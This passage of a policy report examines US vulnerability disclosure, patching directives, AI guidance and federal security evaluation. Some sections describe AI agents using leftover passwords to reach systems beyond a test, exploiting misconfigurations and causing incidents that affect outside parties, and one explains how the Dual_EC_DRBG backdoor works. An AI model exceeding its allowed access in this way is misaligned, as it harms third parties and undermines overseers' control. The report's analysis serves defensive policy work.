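| Submission | The agency with the flaw describes it, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | NSA's secretariat tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
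| Discussion | Experts from the disagreeing agencies look for a consensus | Seven business days |
| Decision | The board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if that fails | The board meets monthly, or sooner if necessary |
| Appeal | An agency that lost the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council system | Notice within five business days |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency usually tells the software's maker | Within seven business days when possible |

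The board can speed this up if attackers are already using the flaw. If it restricts information about a flaw, it has to reconsider the decision every year. It can also choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

Joyce's statement, which Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*, lists four groups of considerations. For defense, the board asks how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether a patch would reach users. It then considers the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and whether the government could get the same results another way. The last two groups cover the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries.

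The charter favors disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. Joyce rejected disclosing every flaw as "unilateral disarmament", since other countries would keep theirs secret. He also doubted that disclosure would often close the particular holes that adversaries were using. But he considered it irresponsible to keep every flaw secret.

There are several exceptions. Flaws that security researchers report for quick disclosure don't go to the board. Nondisclosure and other agreements with companies or foreign governments can limit what the government may reveal. Other exceptions are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws the government holds go to the board.

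Congress has never written the process into law. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to do so in May 2017, and the charter adopted many of the bill's provisions. Andi Wilson, an analyst at the think tank New America, objected that the charter was still "policy not law" and that any administration could change it, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). The White House abolished Joyce's post in 2018, but the process continued.

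Joyce had also promised annual reports with figures, and Congress later made some reporting compulsory. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that 39 flaws were disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were disclosed after cases from earlier years were reconsidered, which suggests that the yearly reviews change some decisions. But the public figures leave out how many flaws the agencies submitted or kept, so 39 could be almost all of the flaws or a small share.

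Congress also required ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws were later patched. ODNI said the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. That is a poor answer, because the charter expects the disclosing agency to follow up with the software's maker. When Zero Day published *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the public had seen only the 2023 appendix, although the reports were supposed to go back to 2018.

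### Whether the process could handle thousands of flaws

Most flaws that AI models find will never reach the board. A company that uses a model to check its own software can fix what it finds without asking the government. A report that an outside researcher sends to Gold Eagle probably falls under the exception for quick disclosure. The 2015 law also limits agencies to using information that companies share under its protection mainly for defensive purposes and against specified serious threats and crimes. This limit should discourage NSA from using such a report to break into a foreign network, but the administration has not publicly explained how Gold Eagle and the equities process fit together.

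The burden on the board would come from the government's own searches. If NSA used a model to find 1,000 flaws in a year, far fewer than the Glasswing companies reported by late May, the secretariat would have to circulate about four every working day. Each of the ten members would then have to check whether it had a stake in them. If the members disagreed about one flaw in ten, the board would get about eight disputes at each monthly meeting, which it could perhaps handle. With 10,000 flaws, there would be 40 notices a day and more than 80 disputes a meeting, too many for the members to examine properly.

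Even without a dispute, the steps of notice, response and disclosure can take 13 business days before the software's maker starts on a patch. This delay mattered less when an adversary was unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. If several governments run similar models on the same popular software, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which weakens Joyce's argument that disclosure seldom fixes the flaws adversaries use.

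If AI models make flaws plentiful, keeping one secret arguably adds little to the total danger, because attackers have plenty of others. But the secret flaw would also be less valuable to NSA, which could find a replacement. The case for secrecy would then be strongest for rare flaws in a few important targets. Agencies could disclose the rest automatically, which would give the board time to discuss the exceptions. The main risk is that agencies would claim too many exceptions, so someone outside NSA would need to check them.

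The nondisclosure terms for early access to covered models presumably protect information about the model. If they also covered the flaws that the model finds in other companies' software, they could limit whom the government may warn. Officials could avoid this by excluding such flaws from the terms.

The security company Rapid7 has called for updates to the equities process in its proposals on AI-found flaws. Rapid7 sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and would benefit if vulnerabilities got more attention, but the arithmetic supports its request.

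### From a list of flaws to a patching deadline

Disclosing flaws faster would shift pressure to the people who install patches. CISA can set deadlines for this work at civilian federal agencies. In November 2021 it started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued at the same time, required agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually within two weeks for recent flaws. Agencies also had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that missed the deadline, according to SecurityWeek.

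If a security company shows CISA evidence that a flaw has been used in an attack, CISA can add the flaw to its public catalog and so order more than a hundred agencies to fix it. But a flaw qualifies only once an attacker is known to have used it, so the catalog doesn't help with a dangerous flaw that a model has found but no one is known to have exploited.

On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the AI order, CISA issued Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) presented the directive as a way to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and put off the rest. In its release, which HSToday published as *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*, CISA linked the directive to section 2(c) of the order, which called for directives to speed up the defense of civilian systems. CISA also credited feedback from agencies about how to prioritize the catalog.

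According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can attackers reach the system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the system?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already got in. The check matters because a patch usually doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures for common flaws and 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new timelines, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

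CISA tried the criteria on one large agency's data. Only 1% of its flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. One agency's data can't settle whether he is right, and the 1% could grow if AI makes more attacks easy to automate.

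Evidence about whether the older deadlines worked is limited. CISA officials cited Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, while the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. Most of these organizations don't have to follow CISA's directives, so the figures don't show how well the agencies did, but they suggest that publishing a list of urgent flaws is not enough to get everybody to fix them.

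The directive already affects some private companies through federal purchasing. On 16 June, FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, announced matching rules on detecting and handling flaws. The rules become mandatory by 7 December (FedRAMP, 2026), so cloud companies will have to follow them to keep their federal approval.

AI test results could also inform these rankings. Rapid7 pointed out that a common method for predicting attacks learns from past attacks, which may not reflect what attackers can do with AI. It wants organizations to take into account verified demonstrations that a model can exploit a flaw. Officials could then treat a flaw as urgent before the first real attack, but they would need to protect the details of the demonstration until a patch was ready.

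### AI findings about cryptography

Ordinary patches cannot fix every weakness. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key, and a better way of solving one could affect every product that depends on that problem. In late 2026, AI developers privately told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had made progress on problems behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The company said the work should not pose an immediate threat.

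Two days later, NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint assessment that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They had consulted the companies that made the discoveries. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* noted that the agencies did not identify the affected systems. The agencies still urged faster upgrades because they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI capabilities.

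On the same day, NSA warned in a separate statement that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as conflicting with the joint statement NSA had just signed. But Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements addressed different questions. Well-designed encryption can be safe today while an adversary stores encrypted messages in the hope of reading them years later.

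Povolny's explanation is persuasive. A medical record that must stay private for 30 years needs stronger protection than a password that expires next week, and no later upgrade can protect a copy already stolen. NSA therefore advised agencies with national security systems to move to post-quantum methods and to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that backed the call in a joint statement, which Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) called rare.

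Officials and the six companies in the White House Accord reaffirmed the assessment after their December meeting, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, whose report drew on Reuters. The companies' agreement makes the assessment somewhat more credible, since OpenAI and Anthropic know a great deal about what their models can do. But it isn't independent confirmation, because the agencies had relied on AI companies for the original assessment. Outside cryptographers couldn't check the assessment without knowing which systems the discoveries affect, and publishing that information too early could help attackers.

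## How testing becomes technical guidance

Technical guidance is meant to change how organizations build and run their systems. Unlike a patch, which fixes one flaw in one product, it can also protect them against flaws that nobody has found yet. Guidance could be the main way outsiders benefit from tests whose results officials keep secret. So far, though, most federal guidance on AI security has come from workshops, older standards and experience with incidents, and only a little of it openly draws on tests of models.

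### From a finding to a requirement

Suppose CAISI tests several AI agents and finds that they often use passwords left on the test machines to reach computers outside the exercise. That finding could become a requirement in five steps:

1. **Draft.** NIST staff turn the finding into advice, such as giving an agent only passwords that expire when its task ends.
2. **Agency comment.** NSA might ask NIST to remove a detail that would help attackers, and CISA might object that small hospitals couldn't follow the advice. Federal law requires NIST to consult NSA and other agencies on its security standards and guidelines.
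3. **Public comment.** NIST publishes the draft and anyone can respond. Recent AI drafts have allowed between 45 and 90 days.
4. **Publication.** NIST revises the text and issues a final version.
5. **Adoption by reference.** An official with legal power, for instance at OMB, orders people to follow the document. The order can be a single sentence because all the detail is in the document it cites.

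NIST does not control the fifth step, and most guidance never reaches it. NSA and CISA usually issue joint advisories without public comment, so the advisories come out faster but get less outside scrutiny.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework went through all five steps. In February 2013, after the Senate had failed to pass a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636. He gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework for managing cyber risk and a year to finish it. NIST had to consult NSA, Homeland Security and infrastructure operators, among others, and hold a public review.

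NIST first asked the public which practices already worked, and got more than 200 responses. It held five workshops between April and November, in Washington, Pittsburgh, San Diego, Dallas and Raleigh. The preliminary version came out in October, slightly late because of a government shutdown, and the public had until mid-December to comment. Industry groups objected to a detailed appendix on privacy, which NIST replaced with shorter text. Version 1.0 came out on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

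The Framework sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under these it listed 98 outcomes, such as managing the credentials of authorized users, and cited existing standards that explain how to achieve each one. An organization using the Framework compares its current practices with its goals, then works on the gaps. Little of this was new, and it was not based on a program of secret tests. The Framework was useful mainly because engineers, executives and suppliers could use the same vocabulary.

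Obama also told regulators to check whether their rules were sufficient in light of the Framework, and to propose changes if they weren't. Those changes could have made parts of the Framework compulsory for companies. But in May 2014, the White House concluded that existing rules and voluntary cooperation were enough. Congress wrote NIST's role into law that December, and barred regulators from using information that companies gave NIST for this work to regulate those companies.

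President Trump made the Framework compulsory for federal agencies in May 2017, 39 months after its publication. Executive Order 13800 told every agency head to use it "or any successor document" to manage cyber risk, and to report within 90 days. Its use remained voluntary for companies. Because the order covers successor documents, NIST can change what agencies are required to do by revising the Framework. When it published version 2.0 in February 2024, which added governance as a sixth function, agencies had to use the new version and no new order was needed.

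There is little evidence on how many companies have adopted the Framework. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that 30% of American organizations used it in 2015. A 2016 survey of 338 security professionals for the security company Tenable found 29%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that none of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had measured adoption in their sectors. By 2022, agencies had done so for three of the 16 sectors. These figures show that many organizations used the Framework, but they don't measure whether it prevented break-ins.

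Making it compulsory did not quickly make agencies secure either. A year after Trump's order, OMB and Homeland Security reviewed 96 agencies and rated the security programs of 71 as "at risk" or "high risk". A year is a short time to fix old computer systems, and officials could at least see where the problems were from the reports Trump had demanded.

Some states have given companies a legal reason to follow the Framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defense against some data breach lawsuits if its security program reasonably conforms to the Framework or one of several other standards.

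### Joint guidance from NSA, CISA and their allies

In April 2024, NSA's AI Security Center, CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published advice for organizations that deploy AI systems built by others. They recommended securing the computers around the model, protecting its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and monitoring its use. The Commerce Department's institute signed its first testing agreements four months later, so the advice can't have drawn on tests done under them.

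A second publication, in May 2025, covered the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems. According to HSToday, NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued it. They advised organizations to check where data came from and to guard against data that an attacker had altered. Organizations can follow this advice without knowing how well any AI model can hack.

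The third publication, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, presents testing mainly as not yet good enough. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026, together with NSA and agencies from the same four allied countries. The agencies advised organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods and standards mature. TinyFish, an AI agent company that quoted the passage, inferred that current tests cannot certify an agent as safe. On this reading, which is reasonable, the agencies gave the advice because of what testing couldn't yet establish. NSA only "encouraged" organizations to adopt the measures.

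NSA (2026) followed in September with a sheet on basic cyber hygiene, justifying the advice by noting that attackers were using AI to automate intrusions and exploit poor security habits. Again, the stated reason was what adversaries were doing rather than how models had performed in a government test.

The October 2026 practices on AI incidents have the clearest connection with testing. According to ExecutiveGov, which cited NIST, they draw on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the agencies advise developers to give each agent only the access it needs, use test machines once where possible, and limit communication between agents. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump told agencies in September 2026 to use the new term.)

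The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This seems to be based on experience, but the practices on technical controls cite no test, model or success rate to support it, so developers have nothing to check "frequently" against.

Many of the recommendations carry a code from version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework. The advice on limiting an agent's access, for example, refers to PR.AA-05, the Framework's entry on access permissions. A company that already uses the Framework can fit the new advice into its existing security program. This makes it easier to spread guidance on a technology the Framework was not originally written for.

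The May guidance advised designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents before the October practices did, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called the practices the first government effort to do so. The newer part of the October practices is their coverage of agents that exceed their instructions while a developer is still training or testing them.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticized the scope of the agencies' advice in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By his count, about half of the incidents that four AI companies had disclosed since July reached an outside party, yet the advice is mainly for the laboratories. He also noted that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through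 which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, but he has a point, because a victim's account logs are evidence that the agent didn't write.

His objection to the definition of an incident is weaker. The agencies treat a hijacked agent's actions as "instructed", so they don't count a hijacking as a control incident. But it can still be a cybersecurity incident under the existing federal definition, and older guidance covers such incidents.

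### NIST's guidance on testing and securing AI

CAISSI also develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Much of this guidance has been about how to test models, and it includes few findings about what they can do.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge". Civil rights groups praised the effort in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to expand it. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, but in July an international network of AI testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), was already referring readers to the draft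 for advice on testing agents. Evaluators abroad may therefore be relying on passages that NIST will change in response to the comments.

NIST's AI 800-3 uses the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current techniques. The benchmarks covered science, reasoning and general knowledge, so the document offers nothing new about hacking. Its intended readers include buyers of AI, who need to know whether a two-point gap between models reflects a real difference or only uncertainty in the scores.

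NIST relied on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research for AI 800-4, which covers monitoring systems after deployment. A further draft gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

In November 2026 the center turned to measuring "uplift", the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it, which benchmark scores don't show. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about how to measure it.

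NIST also has a way to turn testing methods into industry standards. Since March 2025 it has been preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it hands to private standards bodies, and it chose AI testing as one of the first two topics. ExecutiveGov reported that a task group of the NIST AI Consortium works on the drafts. Federal law requires agencies to prefer private consensus standards to their own where practical, so a NIST draft could become an industry standard that the government then writes into its contracts.

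NIST's two main projects on securing AI systems seem to have developed independently of model testing. The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, defending networks with AI and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), held a workshop in January and three online sessions in the spring, and planned a fuller draft for 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) did not come out until August. In mid-November NIST was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*.

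The other project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls, to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned "overlays", or tailored selections of controls, including two for AI agents and one for AI developers. They could become binding faster than the Profile because civilian agencies already have to choose their controls from SP 800-53. But the latest text is an outline from January 2026 on predictive AI, and in October NIST changed only the project's name. The overlays also rely on other NIST documents, including AI 800-1, an unfinished guide to managing misuse. Another is an AI supplement to the secure software guideline that became the basis of an attestation for federal suppliers.

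| Document | Latest status | Connection with model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on deploying AI | Final, April 2024 | Predates the first federal testing agreements |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Final, May 2025 | No apparent connection; concerns data |
| Joint guidance on AI agents | Final, May 2026 | Advises caution until evaluation methods mature |
| Joint practices on AI incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Draws on CAISSI's testing experience; its technical controls cite no results |
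| AI 800-1, misuse of models | Second draft, January 2025 | Advises developers on managing misuse risk |
| AI 800-2, benchmarks | First draft; comments closed March 2026 | Explains how to run tests |
| AI 800-3, statistics | Published | Uses results from 22 models, none on cyber tasks |
| AI 800-4, monitoring | Published | Relies on workshops and published research |
| AI 200-2, custom tests | First draft; comments closed October 2026 | Explains how to design tests |
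| SP 2400-801, uplift | First draft; comments close February 2027 | Covers how to measure uplift |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; NIST reviewing comments | Builds on the Framework and workshops |
| Control overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Build on other NIST guidance |

Two more projects are at an early stage. NIST took comments on a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* until late September 2026. After a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to incident response. The update may have one part on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond.

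### NSA's record in civilian encryption

NSA now co-signs AI guidance with NIST and CISA. It has advised civilian standard setters on encryption for fifty years, with mixed results, so readers have some reason to ask whether its advice serves them or its own intelligence gathering.

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the Bureau asked NSA to examine it. According to a declassified internal NSA history, NSA wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so going from 64 to 56 made a complete search $2^8 = 256$ times as fast. The Bureau adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). That year two Stanford cryptographers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, estimated that a $20 million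 machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

Critics also suspected NSA of hiding a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, but the tables turned out to be unusually strong. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to break ciphers, and found that DES resisted it well. IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that the designers had known about the technique in 1974 and kept it secret at NSA's request. NSA had therefore helped produce a cipher that resisted clever attacks but that anyone who could afford enough computers could break.

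Congress tried to limit NSA's influence in the Computer Security Act of 1987, after President Reagan gave the agency a role in protecting unclassified civilian systems. The act put the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) in charge of standards for those systems, with NSA as a technical adviser. But in 1989 NIST and NSA signed a memorandum that created a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review security techniques before NIST made them public, and either agency could take a disagreement to more senior officials. GAO warned that this seemed to give NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended.

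The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip would encrypt phone calls with a classified NSA cipher. Two government bodies would each hold half of its key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The administration let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they found no significant weakness in it. NIST made the design a voluntary standard in February 1994, despite overwhelming opposition in the public comments. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access system around the cipher that let users disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

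NSA's reputation suffered most from Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, which NIST included in a 2006 standard. It used two published points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, and NSA had supplied the default values. From a secret number $s$, the generator calculated its output from $sQ$ and its next secret number from $sP$. The two points are related by some number $d$, with $P = dQ$. Working out $d$ from the points is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked $d$ first. That person could see an output, guess the few missing bits to recover $sQ$, and multiply by $d$:

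$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

This gives the generator's next secret number, and so all its later output. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007, but NIST kept the method. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, apparently including this one. Nobody has publicly proved that NSA kept $d$. Michael Wertheimer, NSA's former research director, later called the agency's failure to drop support for the method after 2007 "regrettable".

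The weakness also put American products at risk. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that someone had replaced the $Q$ in its version of the generator. Whoever did this could have gained the kind of access that critics suspected NSA wanted.

NIST advised people to stop using the method within days of the 2013 reports and removed it from its draft standard in April 2014. A panel of outside experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject NSA's advice when necessary. In 2016 NIST published a policy committing it to develop cryptographic standards transparently and openly. The law still requires NIST to consult NSA.

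NIST had already shown that it could work more openly. Between 1997 and 2001 it ran a public competition to replace DES, and a Belgian design won. It began a similar process for post-quantum encryption in 2016. In 2022 outside researchers broke two of the candidates, one of them in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither had become a standard, so public review exposed the flaws in time. But NIST still adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, five years after the first competition ended, which suggests that public review protects only the standards that go through it.

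### What a classified finding can contribute

The encryption cases suggest asking whether readers can check a piece of advice for themselves. Limiting an AI agent's access to other computers is sensible whatever NSA's motives are. But outsiders could not check where the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG came from, and they can't check NSA's current benchmark for hacking ability, so in such cases they have to trust the agency.

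A classified finding can still improve public guidance, mainly by helping agencies decide what to recommend first. Suppose NSA finds that a model takes over a simulated hospital network in nine of 20 attempts, usually through the same remote maintenance tool, left on its factory settings. NSA could tell the toolmaker privately, and agencies could use public guidance to advise hospitals to restrict remote maintenance this month. The hospitals would be better protected without learning how the attack worked.

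However, they would lose most of what they need to judge the advice. They wouldn't know the success rate, whether the simulated network had defenders, or whether the tool they use was the one tested. If the advice appeared in a list of 50 measures, a hospital with two computer technicians couldn't tell that it mattered more than the other 49. The hospital also wouldn't know when the advice had become obsolete. Officials could reduce these losses by stating how urgent each measure is and how confident they are in it, and by releasing the details once a fix is available. They could also let cleared outsiders examine the evidence, as long as those reviewers see the whole system. The Clipper reviewers saw only one part.

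Secrecy also keeps other designers from learning the general lesson. DES's substitution tables resisted differential cryptanalysis, but the public didn't know which attack they were protecting against. In 1987 Japanese cryptographers published a cipher called FEAL, and Biham and Shamir broke it with differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and NSA had kept secret since the 1970s.

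## How security evaluation became a condition of federal purchasing

A company can ignore NIST's guidance until a purchasing officer makes following it a condition of a sale. Since the 1980s, federal agencies have required security evaluations when buying operating systems, encryption, cloud services, software in general and the work of defense contractors. The encryption and cloud requirements still apply, but the government has abandoned, loosened or suspended much of the rest, usually because checking took too long or cost too much.

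### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s the military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its advisers concluded that no available system could safely keep their files apart. The Defense Department first paid contractors to build better systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a department official, pushed instead for the government to publish criteria and test the products that computer companies were already selling. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that Walker considered housing the testers at what is now NIST, but the department set up their center at NSA in 1981.

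In August 1983 the center published its criteria, which had an orange cover and sorted products into classes. In C2, a fairly basic class, each user logged in individually, file owners decided who could read their files, and the system recorded what users did. In B1 the system itself enforced secrecy labels, so a user with a Secret clearance couldn't open a Top Secret file even if its owner agreed. In A1, the highest class, the developer had to verify the design mathematically. The center published its ratings in an Evaluated Products List, which the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* described to vendors as a guide to each product's relative security merit.

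NSA expected companies to get a C2 rating for their existing products and then earn higher ratings, but most never did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, and Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, had cancelled its high-security evaluation because too few customers wanted the product.

The evaluations were slow: the center finished 16 between 1984 and 1989, according to Lipner's figures. Disagreements between vendors and evaluators about what the criteria meant caused some of the delay. A draft of the criteria had used IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, but RACF received a C1 rating, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of old data. One participant in the program's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators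 also demanded detailed design documents even for the lower classes, so companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers didn't use.

In 1987 an interagency committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, nine years after the Orange Book came out. The Defense Department accepted other safeguards, such as physical controls, where adding the security features would cost too much or disrupt operations. Such exceptions were hard to avoid, since only about a dozen C2 evaluations were complete by 1990. The center completed the most evaluations in 1994, two years after the deadline, when it finished 17.

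The rule led most major vendors to submit their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and an agency would have struggled to buy one that had not gone through it. But the ratings often arrived late in a product's life. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and got its C2 rating in December 1999, less than three months before Microsoft released its successor, Windows 2000. The evaluation covered servers and workstations in six roles, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*.

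NSA evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and companies selling abroad needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s the United States and its allies agreed on a single replacement, the Common Criteria, under which member countries accept each other's certificates. In January 2000 the committee for national security systems adopted a rule that, from July 2002, agencies could buy security products for those systems only if the products had passed a Common Criteria evaluation or NIST's encryption program, again with exceptions.

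By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial software and showing that evaluated products resisted attacks no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It switched to narrow tests of specified functions.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. He reviewed its drafts and knew the program well, though he later worked for Microsoft, which had to go through the evaluations. He accepts that the book made vendors pay more attention to security and that C2 features are common today, but he doubts anyone can say whether vendors would have added them anyway.

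### Encryption modules

NIST's standard FIPS 140 covers only the cryptographic module, the part of a product that encrypts and decrypts data, such as a chip in a disk drive or a software library in a phone. NIST published FIPS 140-1 in January 1994 and opened a validation program with the Canadian government the following year. After mid-1997, agencies could encrypt sensitive unclassified data only with validated modules.

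The Secretary of Commerce makes the standard compulsory for agencies, and in 2002 Congress ended agency heads' power to waive it. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted. A company therefore can't sell an agency an unvalidated product for encrypting data, even if the product is excellent.

The company hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module against a fixed list of requirements (NIST, 2016). The laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, who send back questions and eventually issue a certificate. Some of the tests have one right answer, because every correct implementation of a cipher turns the same key and message into the same output. This leaves less room for the arguments that slowed Orange Book evaluations.

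NIST's early figures showed that laboratories found security flaws in nearly half of the modules they tested during validation. But a module that meets the standard can still be weak if the standard is flawed. For example, the program validated products that used Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NSA could have built with a back door.

Companies complain mainly about the wait for validation. NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" in 2022. Two years later it offered interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review but lasted two years instead of the usual five, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. Lawlor (2025), who works for another laboratory, estimated that in September 2025 there were 236 modules in process and perhaps 15 people to handle them. NIST hoped to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

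It came fairly close. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 modules on 24 November 2026, and only 12 of the 174 listed by name were waiting for a first review. Eight of the 12 had joined since late October. The other four, all storage devices from the SK hynix group, had waited since 2025, possibly because nobody had paid the fee NIST requires before a review can start. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the wait for a review at close to two years, which now looks out of date.

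The whole process still takes a long time, even though the queue is shorter. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the security company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, NIST's list showed that reviewers were still dealing with comments on it, and those six months don't include the laboratory testing before submission. ABI Research estimated that the full process takes 18 to 30 months and costs over $200,000.

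Certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, stopped counting for new systems on 21 September 2026, though agencies may keep the older modules in systems they already run. A supplier whose replacement module was still delayed in review could therefore keep its existing federal users but lose new sales.

### Cloud services

Cloud computing led many agencies to review the same services separately. In December 2011 OMB told them to share the work through FedRAMP, the cloud approval program. An independent assessor paid by the cloud company checks the service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. A joint board of the chief information officers of Defense, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration could then grant provisional approval. Alternatively, one agency could approve the service for itself and let others reuse its work.

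Agencies had two and a half years from the memorandum, until June 2014, to bring their existing cloud services into FedRAMP. But in 2019 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed still did not always use the program, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. OMB had not monitored agencies closely enough to know whether they were complying.

The joint board also selected only about a dozen services a year for review, so most companies needed to find an agency willing to sponsor them. Some companies told GAO that approval had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. A small company could spend most of that money before it knew whether any agency would buy its service.

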